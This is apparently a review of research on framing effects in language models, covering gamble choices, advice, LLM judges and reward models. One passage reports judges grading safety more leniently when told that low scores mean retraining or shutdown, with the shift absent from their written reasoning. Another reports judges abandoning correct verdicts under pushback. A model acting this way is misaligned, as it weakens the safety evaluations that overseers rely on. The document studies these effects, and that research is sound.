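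The results from 2023 and 2025 are compatible if pretraining creates tendencies and tuning makes them more apparent. But tuning does not always push a model towards human biases. In OLMo, it moved the certainty effect from 0 to −0.13, away from the human pattern. The cross-tuning experiment swapped only instruction data, so it can't show what RLHF adds.

### Training for reasoning

In Ge and colleagues' experiment on gambles, reasoning models chose more consistently than conversational ones. The open models included three pairs matched by family and size, each with a conversational version and a version for mathematics or extended reasoning. The reasoning version came much closer to maximising expected payoff in all three pairs.

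To describe the difference, the researchers fitted a version of prospect theory in which the chance of choosing option A depends on the gap in value between the options:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Here β measures how consistently a model picks the better option. When β is near 0, the model chooses almost at random. If the better option is ahead by 0.01 on a scale where the largest payoff is 1, a model with a β of 57 picks it 64% of the time, and one with a β of 1,000 picks it almost every time. The fit capped β at 1,000.

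| Pair | β for gains, conversational → reasoning | β for losses, conversational → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 → 1,000 | 0.01 → 403 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56 → 726 | 0.01 → 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 → 1,000 | 121 → 1,000 |

In the two Qwen pairs, the exponent of the value curve hardly changed, going from 0.84 to 0.85 and from 0.94 to 0.87. The reasoning versions seem to have similar attitudes to risk but apply them far more reliably. However, three pairs of gambles are too few to estimate these values precisely, and a β near 0 doesn't have to mean random choice. A model that always picked the first option would also have a β near 0, because the formula doesn't include the order of the options.

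Olmo 3's developers released versions from successive stages of training, and comparing them gives a hint about when the difference arises. The reasoning version was already highly decisive after the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers. Later preference training and reinforcement learning had little further effect.

The conversational Olmo began as a copy of that first-stage reasoning model. After tuning on conversational examples, its β fell from 1,000 to 309 for gains and from 509 to 130 for losses. A model can therefore learn to reason and then lose the consistency that came with it. Consistency may depend on whether the model still works through the problem when it answers.

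Training could also matter more than size. Larger open models generally resembled both people and the payoff-maximising agent more than smaller ones did. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking resembled both more closely than did Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial conversational model that may well be larger.

Reasoning training helped less reliably when models had to work out the odds from lists of past payoffs than when the prompt stated the numbers they needed. With the lists, the β of Qwen2.5's mathematical version fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to less than 1 for losses, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking's stayed above 500 for both.

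### Consistent gambles, changing advice

The wins and losses in Ge and colleagues' study are different outcomes, so a model that is consistent on their measure can still be affected by wording. Advice is a stricter test, because the facts can stay the same while the wording changes. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 high-stakes situations, each with several probabilities. In one, a person is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. One prompt gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance that it will not. The model recommends "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

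GPT-5 changed its recommendation between the two wordings in 33.4% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 32.6%. Both are reasoning models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the models that chose consistently in Ge and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4.1-mini, a conversational model, changed its recommendation slightly less often, in 29.2% of cases.

Differences in the answer options account for part of this apparent conflict. GPT-5 switched between "yes" and "no" in only 1.5% of pairs, and Gemini in only 0.2%. Nearly all their other changes were to or from "uncertain", which was not an option in the gambles. If it had been, the reasoning models might have looked less consistent there too.

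Gemini's rate is also less certain. Gemini changed its recommendation in only 14.1% of cases when given more conversational prompts for 32 of the situations. The new phrasing made little difference on average across the three models tested this way, so it is unclear whether Gemini's lower rate comes from the phrasing or the choice of situations.

A further explanation, which neither study tested, is that calculation can settle the gambles but not the requests for advice. One option in each gamble pays better on average, so a model that does the arithmetic has its answer, and the wording no longer matters. For the startup, the sum would be:

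average result = 0.6 × gain − 0.4 × loss

The investment makes money on average if the possible gain is more than two-thirds of the possible loss. But the prompt doesn't state either amount, or how much losing 40% of their savings would hurt this person. The model has to assume these values, and the wording may influence what it assumes. Both prompts omit the same values, so the omission doesn't justify changing the answer, and a consistent adviser could answer "uncertain" both times.

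Payne found that the effect disappeared when GPT-4o and o3 saw a problem in purely mathematical form, which fits this explanation. Bose's results complicate it. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120B answered consistently across framings even on the disease problem, which arithmetic can't decide, because it habitually chose the sure option.

Adding the possible gain and loss to the advice prompts would test the explanation. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then stopped changing their recommendations, the missing values were probably the reason for the changes. If they kept changing them, the ability to calculate would not be preventing the framing effect.

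### Framing or a missed "not"

The loss wording in these prompts contains "not". A weak model might overlook it and read "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive outcome" as a 40% chance of a positive outcome. Its advice would then change with the wording because it misread the facts, and a researcher could mistake this error for a framing effect.

Zhang and colleagues' results provide a way to check, because the models also rated the risk of each action from 1 to 5. Let r(p) be the rating that a model gives when it thinks the chance of success is p. Under gain wording the rating is r(p). A model that missed every "not" would give r(1 − p) under loss wording. The prompts used chances of success of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and replacing p with 1 − p gives the same four numbers in reverse order. The average rating would therefore be identical under both wordings:

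[r(80%) + r(60%) + r(40%) + r(20%)] / 4 = [r(20%) + r(40%) + r(60%) + r(80%)] / 4

The same holds for a model that misses the "not" in a fixed share of cases. In fact, loss wording raised the average risk rating in all seven models. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, had the largest increase, at 0.73 points, and also changed the most recommendations.

The results across probabilities also show that missed negations can't be the main cause of the shift in risk ratings. When the true chance of success is 20%, the loss prompt mentions an 80% chance of failure. A model that missed the "not" would treat this as an 80% chance of success and rate the action as less risky. Instead, the average risk rating across the seven models rose by 0.54 points, the largest increase at any of the four probabilities. Occasional misreadings could still account for some of the changed recommendations.

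Researchers could rule out more of these errors by first asking a model for the chance of success and dropping the items it gets wrong. They could also use pairs without a negation, such as "90% survival" and "10% mortality". Tests of AI judges need the same care, because a model that answers "Is this answer incorrect?" badly may have trouble with the negative wording.

### The newest models tested

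Newer models do not reliably give steadier advice. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63% of cases, and its successor GPT-4.1-mini in 29%, but the later GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in early 2026 and the newest model in any of these comparisons, changed its recommendation in 23% of cases.

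## Experiments on language models as judges

Developers use language models to grade far more text than people could read. They use the grades to rank models, filter messages and decide which drafts need another attempt. If the wording of the judge's prompt or a number left over in it changes the grade, two teams can get different grades for the same response.

### Three ways to ask for a grade

| Form of grading | What the judge returns | How wording can enter | How an earlier number or verdict can enter |
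|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A number on a scale | The order, labels and descriptions of the points on the scale | A score from an earlier round, or an example shown with its score |
| Yes-or-no verdict | "Yes" or "no", "safe" or "unsafe" | The polarity of the question | A label from an earlier check |
| Pairwise choice | The better of two responses | The instructions, and the order of the responses | An earlier verdict on the same pair |

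Wording has the most opportunity to affect a judgment when the judge gives scores, because the prompt has to explain the scale. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the responses fixed and changed only how the prompt presented a five-point scale. When the prompt described the scores from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5, GPT-4o changed its score for 24% of the responses in one test set, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B changed 46%. Replacing the digits with Roman numerals changed 17% of GPT-4o's scores.

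These changes did not make GPT-4o a worse judge. Its rank correlation with human scores on that test set was 0.57 with the usual order and 0.58 with the reversed one. Many of the changed scores were probably for borderline responses, where a 3 and a 4 were about equally defensible. The changes still matter to anyone who relies on a single score or uses a judge's scores as training labels, because small edits to a rubric can shift those scores.

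Adding a scored example had a larger effect. When the prompt included a model answer marked 5, GPT-4o changed 46% of its scores, and they agreed better with human scores. When the example answer was marked 1 to 4, three of the five judges tended to give scores closer to the example's mark. Some developers add such examples on purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes calibrating a judge by inserting a scored answer to a different question, so that the judge uses the scale more consistently.

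*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) describes scores as less robust to prompt changes than pairwise choices are. (The "anchor" in its title is a fixed opponent that every response is compared with, not a number.) But pairwise choices also depend on wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts with similar meanings on ten questions, using two judges and 20 runs each. The majority winner changed in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. Only one of the prompts asked for step-by-step work, so they differed in more than phrasing.

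Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found that position bias moved the first response's share of wins away from 50% by 0.2 to 19 percentage points, depending on the judge. The correlation between response length and verdict stayed below 0.011.

### One question in both polarities

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of how wording affects AI judges. The researchers asked 14 models about the same items twice, once whether a property was present and once whether it was absent. Each time, the models wrote a one-sentence reason and then answered "yes" or "no".

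| Task | Items | Positive question | Negative question | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is it not truthful? | 25% |
| Jailbreak detection | 300 | Did the response provide concrete guidance for a prohibited goal? | Did it avoid such guidance? | 25% |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is it non-toxic? | 18% |
| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is it incorrect? | 17% |

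A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model past its safety rules, so the second task asks whether the attempt worked.

This is question polarity, not gain and loss framing, as Hwang and colleagues themselves point out. With yes-or-no answers, the inconsistency rate is:

inconsistency rate = share answered "yes" twice + share answered "no" twice

A judge that tosses a coin for each question answers "yes" to both questions a quarter of the time and "no" to both a quarter of the time, so its rate is 50%. A judge that always answers "yes" has a rate of 100%. A judge that calls every text toxic answers "yes" and then "no", so it has a rate of 0% however many texts it gets wrong.

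| Judge | Average inconsistency | Lowest and highest task | Agreement bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | 34% to 92% | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 7% to 41% | +2.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.0% | 3% to 12% | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | 3% to 16% | +2.41 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.7% | 20% to 67% | +0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.5% | 45% to 85% | −18.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.7% | 6% to 33% | −2.90 |
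| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.4% | 4% to 71% | −3.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8.2% | 4% to 11% | +1.29 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.0% | 3% to 11% | +2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 6% to 10% | −0.57 |
| o4-mini | 7.6% | 4% to 12% | −0.94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | 3% to 7% | −0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | 2% to 11% | −1.38 |

The smallest Llama model contradicted itself more often than random guessing would. On grammar it gave the same word to both questions 92% of the time, so it was barely responding to the difference between "correct" and "incorrect". Such failures also raise the average contradiction rate for each task, since the averages include several models that few people would choose as judges. Larger models were generally more consistent. The exception was Qwen2.5 14B, which contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items but only 4% of the grammar items.

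Random variation explains little of this. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts, its answers disagreed in 0.8% of cases, compared with 5.7% between the two polarities.

In one case, GPT-5 gave contradictory reasons for its answers. Asked whether a response provided guidance for stealing from a charity, it answered "no" because the response was too vague. Asked whether the same response avoided such guidance, it also answered "no", because the response described a specific tactic. Given this task's wording, some double "no" answers may be less contradictory than they look, because a response that hints at a method arguably neither provides concrete guidance nor fully avoids it.

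### Which judges agree and which reject

The last column of the table shows whether a judge leaned towards "yes" or "no". Its meaning depends on where zero lies. The main text of the paper describes the values as centred on their mean, in which case a positive figure would only mean that a model agreed more than the other models did. The appendix instead subtracts 0.5 from each model's share of "yes" answers. The published values confirm the appendix, because they don't add up to zero, as mean-centred values would. The measure therefore reduces to:

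agreement bias = ½ × (share answered "yes" twice − share answered "no" twice)

A value of zero on this measure means equal numbers of double "yes" and double "no" answers. All four Llama models leaned towards agreement, all four OpenAI models leaned towards rejection, and the Qwen models were split.

The figures look small because the formula halves the difference and most answers are consistent, but the lean is strong among the contradictions alone. GPT-5 gave about four double "no" answers for every double "yes", an estimate based on its bias, its inconsistency rates and the sizes of the tasks. Llama 3.3 70B had about the reverse ratio. The smallest Llama had a bias near zero because its many contradictions were evenly divided, so a model can judge terribly and still score as neutral on this measure.

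Flipping the question doesn't reveal why a judge leans one way. A model that answers "no" to both versions may tend not to endorse claims, may favour the word "no", or may favour whichever answer the prompt lists last. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated these possibilities by varying the question's polarity and the answers' order and labels in 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models. The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer words and their positions. In several of the newest models, by contrast, flipping the question made almost no difference, but the models still favoured a particular verdict.

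Although those trials used 20 moral dilemmas rather than grading tasks, they make it risky to call the OpenAI judges strict or the Llama judges lenient from Hwang and colleagues' results. They also mean that a low inconsistency rate doesn't rule out a bias that both polarities share.

### How 6% could change a safety result

Suppose a judge with an inconsistency rate of 6%, close to GPT-5-mini's, grades two models on a benchmark with 300 items, the size of the jailbreak task. If it grades one response per item from each model, it contradicts itself on 18 responses from each.

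When the question is "Did the response provide guidance?", "yes" counts as unsafe. When it is "Did the response avoid guidance?", "no" counts as unsafe. A response that gets "no" twice therefore passes on the first question and fails on the second, and one that gets "yes" twice does the opposite. Suppose the contradictions fall like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on both questions | 30 | 30 |
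| "Yes" to both (unsafe on the first question only) | 0 | 9 |
| "No" to both (unsafe on the second question only) | 18 | 9 |
| Unsafe rate, "Did it provide guidance?" | 30 / 300 = 10% | 39 / 300 = 13% |
| Unsafe rate, "Did it avoid guidance?" | 48 / 300 = 16% | 39 / 300 = 13% |

Model A is rated safer than the other model on the first question but less safe on the second, although neither model's responses have changed. If a company released only models with an unsafe rate below 12%, Model A's release would also depend on which question was used.

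Switching the question changes a model's unsafe rate by the share of cases where it answers "no" to both questions minus the share where it answers "yes" to both. If a model answers inconsistently in 6% of cases, its unsafe rate can move by up to 6 points, and the gap between two such models can move by up to 12.

Real effects would usually be smaller. With GPT-5's ratio of about four to one, 18 contradictions would become roughly 14 double "no" answers and 4 double "yes" answers, moving the unsafe rate by about 3 points. A judge that leans one way would also tend to shift both models' scores in the same direction, leaving their order unchanged. The order is most likely to change if the models fail in different ways, for example if one often gives vague partial help while the other either refuses or fully complies. Even with a perfect judge, a three-point lead on 300 prompts could be due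 to chance, so close rankings on a benchmark this size are unreliable.

### An earlier score in the prompt

Many systems ask a judge to grade a draft, send it back for revision if the score is too low, and then grade it again. The first score often stays in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how that score affects the judge, using 20 answers that GPT-5.2 had written to be "competent but not exceptional". They were five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five answers to factual questions.

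Eight judges scored every answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

1. The baseline prompt contained the task, the answer and the scoring guide.
2. The revision prompt added a note that the answer was a revision.
3. The anchored prompt added the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score.

The researchers drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, because only failed answers come back in the workflow they had in mind. They didn't tell the judges it was random. With 100 runs at each of four temperature settings, the experiment produced 185,271 valid scores out of 192,000 attempts. The intervals below reflect variation between the 20 tasks, not between repeated runs.

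| Judge | Change in average score, anchored minus baseline (95% interval) | Change in acceptances (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
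| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | +4.2 |

Scores from seven of the eight judges fell by more than the variation between tasks would explain, though two of the seven only just passed that threshold. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most, and its wide interval means the drop varied greatly between texts. The drop did not consistently grow or shrink with model size, as the middle-sized Llama's scores changed least. Scores for code reviews fell by an average of only 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text.

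The effect of framing on acceptances depends on how many scores lie just above the pass mark. Llama 3.2 3B's and Qwen2.5 7B's scores dropped by similar amounts, but Qwen's acceptances fell nearly three times as far. A system that sends back every answer below 4 would make Claude's users pay for many extra revisions of work that Claude would have accepted without the framing.

Scores might have fallen because answers already near 5 could only go down. To test this, Kapetanovic and colleagues checked the 60 combinations of judge and task with a baseline average between 3 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23, so the 5-point limit doesn't fully explain the decline.

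### Whether the number itself matters

If the judges were anchoring on the number itself, a prior score of 3.9 should lower the new score less than a prior score of 1 does. The evidence on this is mixed. When GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing, the probability that its score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100% if the prompt included a prior score, whatever that score was. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this pattern as threshold-like, because the effect depends only on whether a prior score is present.

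But the judges could give decimals, and the first digit doesn't show whether a 4.2 became a 4.6. When GPT-4.1 graded a summary, the new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score. That slope is comparable to an anchoring index of 0.27, a little below the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune experiment. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have responded to the size of the prior score on the summary, while on the other text the available measure detected only an effect of its presence. No judge in the main experiment saw a prior score above the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would raise grades.

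The experiment also lacks a control with an irrelevant number. The anchored prompt adds an attempt number and a prior score to the revision prompt and rearranges the surrounding information. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the extra drop to the score alone. A matched prompt could keep the same layout but replace the prior score with an irrelevant number, such as a file size of 2.3 megabytes. If grades fell as far, the number itself would be lowering them; otherwise, the judges would be reacting to knowing that someone had already failed the work.

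The second result seems more likely for strong models, since irrelevant numbers rarely affected them in Huang, Bie and colleagues' experiment. A low score from an earlier judge is also some evidence, and the prompts gave no reason to distrust it. The cause makes little difference, though, to a developer who wants a second, independent opinion. The researchers tried warning the model to ignore the earlier score and telling it to reason step by step in only one scoring task, where neither reduced the drop.

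### Wrong labels in a compliance check

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting away from the rules, or prohibited. An older classifier had got 222 cases wrong and 219 right. GPT-4.1 then judged the same cases again.

GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's errors (48 cases) when the prompt didn't mention the old verdict, but only 11.3% (25 cases) when the prompt included the wrong label, a relative drop of 48%. When the prompt noted that this was a re-examination but left out the label, GPT-4.1 corrected 23% of the errors, so the note by itself did not lower the rate.

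In the cases the classifier had got right, the researchers inserted a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. It had judged 167 cases correctly without a label, and in 17 of these it switched to the wrong label in the prompt.

So an earlier verdict can affect a judge even if it isn't a number. Giving the label some weight could still be sensible. Across both groups, GPT-4.1 was right in 49% of cases when it saw no label, and the old classifier had been right in 50%, so in the working system the label would have been about as reliable as GPT-4.1's own judgment. The experiment supplied only wrong labels, so it measured the harm from trusting a wrong label but not the benefit from trusting a correct one.

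### Telling a judge what depends on its verdict

A judge's prompt may also explain what the grades are for. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a note about consequences to the prompts of three judges: Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One version of the note said that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be shut down, and a third that models with high scores would be released to millions of users. These consequences don't affect whether a response is safe, so the verdicts should not have changed.

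The largest change on the two safety benchmarks was in DeepSeek-R1's judgments of subtly harmful responses. It called 33.1% of them unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% after the promise of wide release, a drop of 9.8 points. Gupta and colleagues had expected that promise to make judges stricter, because a mistake would reach more people.

The typical effect is much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two benchmarks, but averaging the detailed results in their appendix gives drops of only 0.3 to 2.6. Across the appendix's 72 comparisons, the judges became more lenient in 46, became stricter in 16 and didn't change in 10. On one of the two benchmarks, two of the judges became slightly stricter on average after the promise of release. The overall shift towards leniency is probably real, but it may not appear when testing a single judge on a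 single benchmark.

Leniency can also reduce errors. On one benchmark, the Qwen judge called 10% of the clearly safe responses unsafe with the neutral prompt and 7% with each of the others. But a more lenient judge lets through more of the subtly harmful responses.

Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's written chains of reasoning for any mention of the consequences and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But a count of exactly zero is suspicious, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "production", "permanently" and "consequence". These would probably appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, even if the judge wasn't thinking about its role. The search may have missed part of the text, so the conclusion needs to be checked by hand.

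### Challenging a verdict

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested whether judges change their verdicts after deciding. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compared 100 pairs of responses, giving 200 verdicts. Two verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question, and none changed when they neutrally asked the judge to reconsider.

The researchers then argued for the response that the judge had rejected by expressing doubt, claiming that experts disagreed with the verdict, or offering reasons. The judges changed 49% of their verdicts across the three approaches, and 74% when told that experts disagreed. They were only slightly more likely to abandon verdicts that conflicted with human preferences (54%) than verdicts that matched them (45%). Since most of the original verdicts had matched, 64% of the changes that the researchers could check against human preferences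 were for the worse.

In a second test, the challenge named one of the two responses regardless of which one the judge had chosen, so about half of the challenges supported the judge's verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the judges did not move towards the named response overall. This implies that the judges changed their verdict about as often when a challenge supported it (roughly 21% of the time) as when it opposed it (roughly 18%).

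This looks more like a judge treating any challenge as a sign that it made a mistake than a judge yielding to an argument. Opposing challenges succeeded 49% of the time in one test and about 18% in the other, so neither figure is a dependable estimate.

The effects on rankings differed in the same way. The first kind of challenge changed the positions of six of the eight entries in a ranking built from the verdicts. The second left the ranking of the six named models unchanged when the researchers pooled the three approaches. Both judges date from 2024, and newer models may change their verdicts more or less easily when challenged. But checking whether a judge repeats its verdict is not enough, because a judge that does so 99% of the time can still be easily persuaded to change it.

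### Naming the author

The stated source of a text can affect a model's judgment as much as the instructions do. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from vaccination to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, once with no author named and nine times with different attributions, including a person, a person from a particular country, and a language model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

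With no author named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. The largest overall drop was 6.2%, in DeepSeek Reasoner, which a Chinese company makes. On international relations the drops were larger and very uneven:

| Judge | Drop in agreement on international relations, "a person from China" |
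|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.4% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% |
| Mistral | 4.5% (not significant) |
| o3-mini | 2.6% |

Kapetanovic and colleagues cite this study for a fall in agreement from 95% to 15%. The figures are accurate, but they come from a single example that is not typical of the results. In it, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Ukraine, first as the work of "a person" and then as the work of a person from China.

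Explanations from DeepSeek and Grok 2 suggest that the models sometimes rated how well a statement matched its supposed author's country, when the task was to say whether they agreed with it. DeepSeek gave 0% to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence because a Chinese author would be expected to hold the opposite view. Grok 2 rated a proposal for universal public healthcare at 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the proposal didn't fit the American system.

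Telling a judge who wrote a text adds a fact, so the effect of doing so isn't strictly a framing effect. Who wrote a text can be a legitimate reason to trust a factual claim more or less, but it is hard to see how the writer's nationality could justify rejecting an argument that the judge had just endorsed. A judge that grades essays or job applications will often see names from which it could guess a nationality.

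Labelling the author as a language model had a much smaller effect. Compared with naming no author, it lowered agreement by less than 1% in three of the judges and raised it by 0.6% in o3-mini.

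## Experiments on reward models

Developers use a reward model's scores to train another model, so a framing effect in those scores matters most if it changes what that model learns.

### From preferences to scores

The standard way to turn people's recorded preferences into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, state for two responses to the same prompt, A and B, with scores r(A) and r(B):

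P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 0.5, and the formula gives a 62% chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss for each pair:

loss = −ln P(the response that the person chose)

In the example, the loss is 0.47 if the person chose A and 0.97 if the person chose B. A choice of B therefore changes the scores more and reduces A's lead.

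Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. If the wording of the prompt adds the same amount c to both, it cancels out:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

Wording inside one response doesn't cancel, and neither does prompt wording that affects the two responses unequally. The figures below are invented to show the difference:

| Effect of the wording | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of preferring A |
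|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.0 | 62% |
| Prompt wording adds 0.7 to both | 2.2 | 1.7 | 62% |
| Wording inside B adds 0.7 to B | 1.5 | 1.7 | 45% |
| Prompt wording adds 0.5 to A only | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |

The shift also cancels out when developers use the scores to train another model. In best-of-n sampling, they generate several responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In group relative policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model learns from how each response scored compared with others to the same prompt. Adding 0.7 to every score changes neither result. A frame in the prompt can therefore influence the trained model only if it raises some responses' scores more than others.

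### Rewording the prompt and both responses

In practice, the effects of rewording the prompt and both responses don't cancel completely. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs with a known better response and had a language model paraphrase the prompt and both responses. They then measured how often a reward model they had trained in the ordinary way picked the better response. Its accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on easy conversations and on reasoning, 7 on harder conversations and 12 on safety.

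These drops probably understate how many preferences flipped, because a flip from wrong to right offsets one from right to wrong. But the researchers checked only a small sample of the paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning or made one response clearer than the other.

Changes that affect the two responses differently can reduce accuracy more. In the mathematics problems, the correct response always had its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, evidently because some reward models had been relying on the box.

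### One-word answers to "greatest" and "worst"

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the wording of a prompt changes which responses a reward model can tell apart. Ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary held between about 128,000 and 256,000 words and word fragments. The researchers repeated this with "best" and with "worst" in place of "greatest".

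To measure sensitivity, the researchers used a published list that rates the emotional tone of words from −5 to 5. They calculated how steeply a model's scores changed with tone, separately for positive and negative words. A steep slope for positive words, for example, means that the model's scores clearly separate mildly positive words from very positive ones.

| Prompt | Words with the steeper slope on average | Models showing this pattern |
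|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | Positive | 8 of 10 |
| Best thing ever | Positive | 9 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | Negative | 5 of 10 |

A change in slope doesn't cancel, because it changes the difference between two responses. But the reversal under "worst" appeared in only half of the models, so it is much less reliable than the result under "best".

Christian and colleagues compare the pattern to an experiment in which people choose between two holidays. When asked which to book, people tend to pick the one with more strong advantages. When asked which to cancel, they tend to pick the same holiday, which also has more strong drawbacks. Booking one holiday amounts to cancelling the other, so the two questions are equivalent. Asking for the "greatest" thing and asking for the "worst" are not equivalent, because a word can be a bad answer to both. It makes sense for a reward model to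 distinguish carefully between terrible things when the question asks for the worst one, so the pattern isn't strictly a framing effect.

The researchers also suggest that reward models may be less sensitive to differences between bad responses because human raters are normally asked which response is better, not which is worse. That would be a problem for safety training, which depends on recognising how harmful a response is. The experiment did not include reward models trained on answers to each question, which would be needed to test this idea.

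Reward models also tended to give common words higher scores. The link was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, and after the researchers adjusted for tone, the number of models fell to two for "best" and five for "greatest" but rose to eight for "worst". The preference is therefore well supported for "worst" but only weakly supported for "best". Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining, where a model learns to give common words high probability. All these results concern one-word answers, and the researchers did not formally test framing with longer ones.

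### An identity phrase before the response

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) placed short phrases such as "I am a woman." in front of responses. In their main example, they trained Llama 2 7B on comments from a legal advice forum on Reddit, treating the comment with more upvotes as the better one.

When two copies of the same comment differed only in an added phrase, the reward model preferred the copy with "I am a woman." to the copy with no phrase in 98.8% of cases, and to the copy with "I am a man." in about 90%. These percentages show how often the model scored one copy higher, not by how much, since even a tiny difference in score decides the result.

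The effect on accuracy is more informative, because the phrase then has to outweigh a real difference between comments. Without any phrases, the model's judgments matched the upvotes 79% of the time.

| Phrase before the better comment | Phrase before the worse comment | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I am a woman." | −18.0 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 |
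| "I am a woman." | None | +9.0 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | −0.1 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a man." | −0.4 |

The last two rows show the cancellation at work. A phrase that could cost the model 18 points of accuracy had almost no effect when it stood before both comments. (These reward models read the two comments together, so the test is not identical to scoring each one separately.)

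The phrase states a fact about the writer, so adding it is closer to naming an author than to framing. Adding "I am a man." also beat adding no phrase 93% of the time, so the effect isn't purely a preference for women. This may be because upvoted Reddit comments often sound personal. On a dataset of machine-written responses, the reward models generally preferred responses without either gender phrase, perhaps because such phrases are out of place in a chatbot's answer.

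Kumar and colleagues traced the bias mostly to the preference data. Different base models favoured different phrases before preference training, but converged on similar preferences after training on the Reddit data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also examines the training data to explain why reward models rely on surface features such as length. These features had a correlation of 0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

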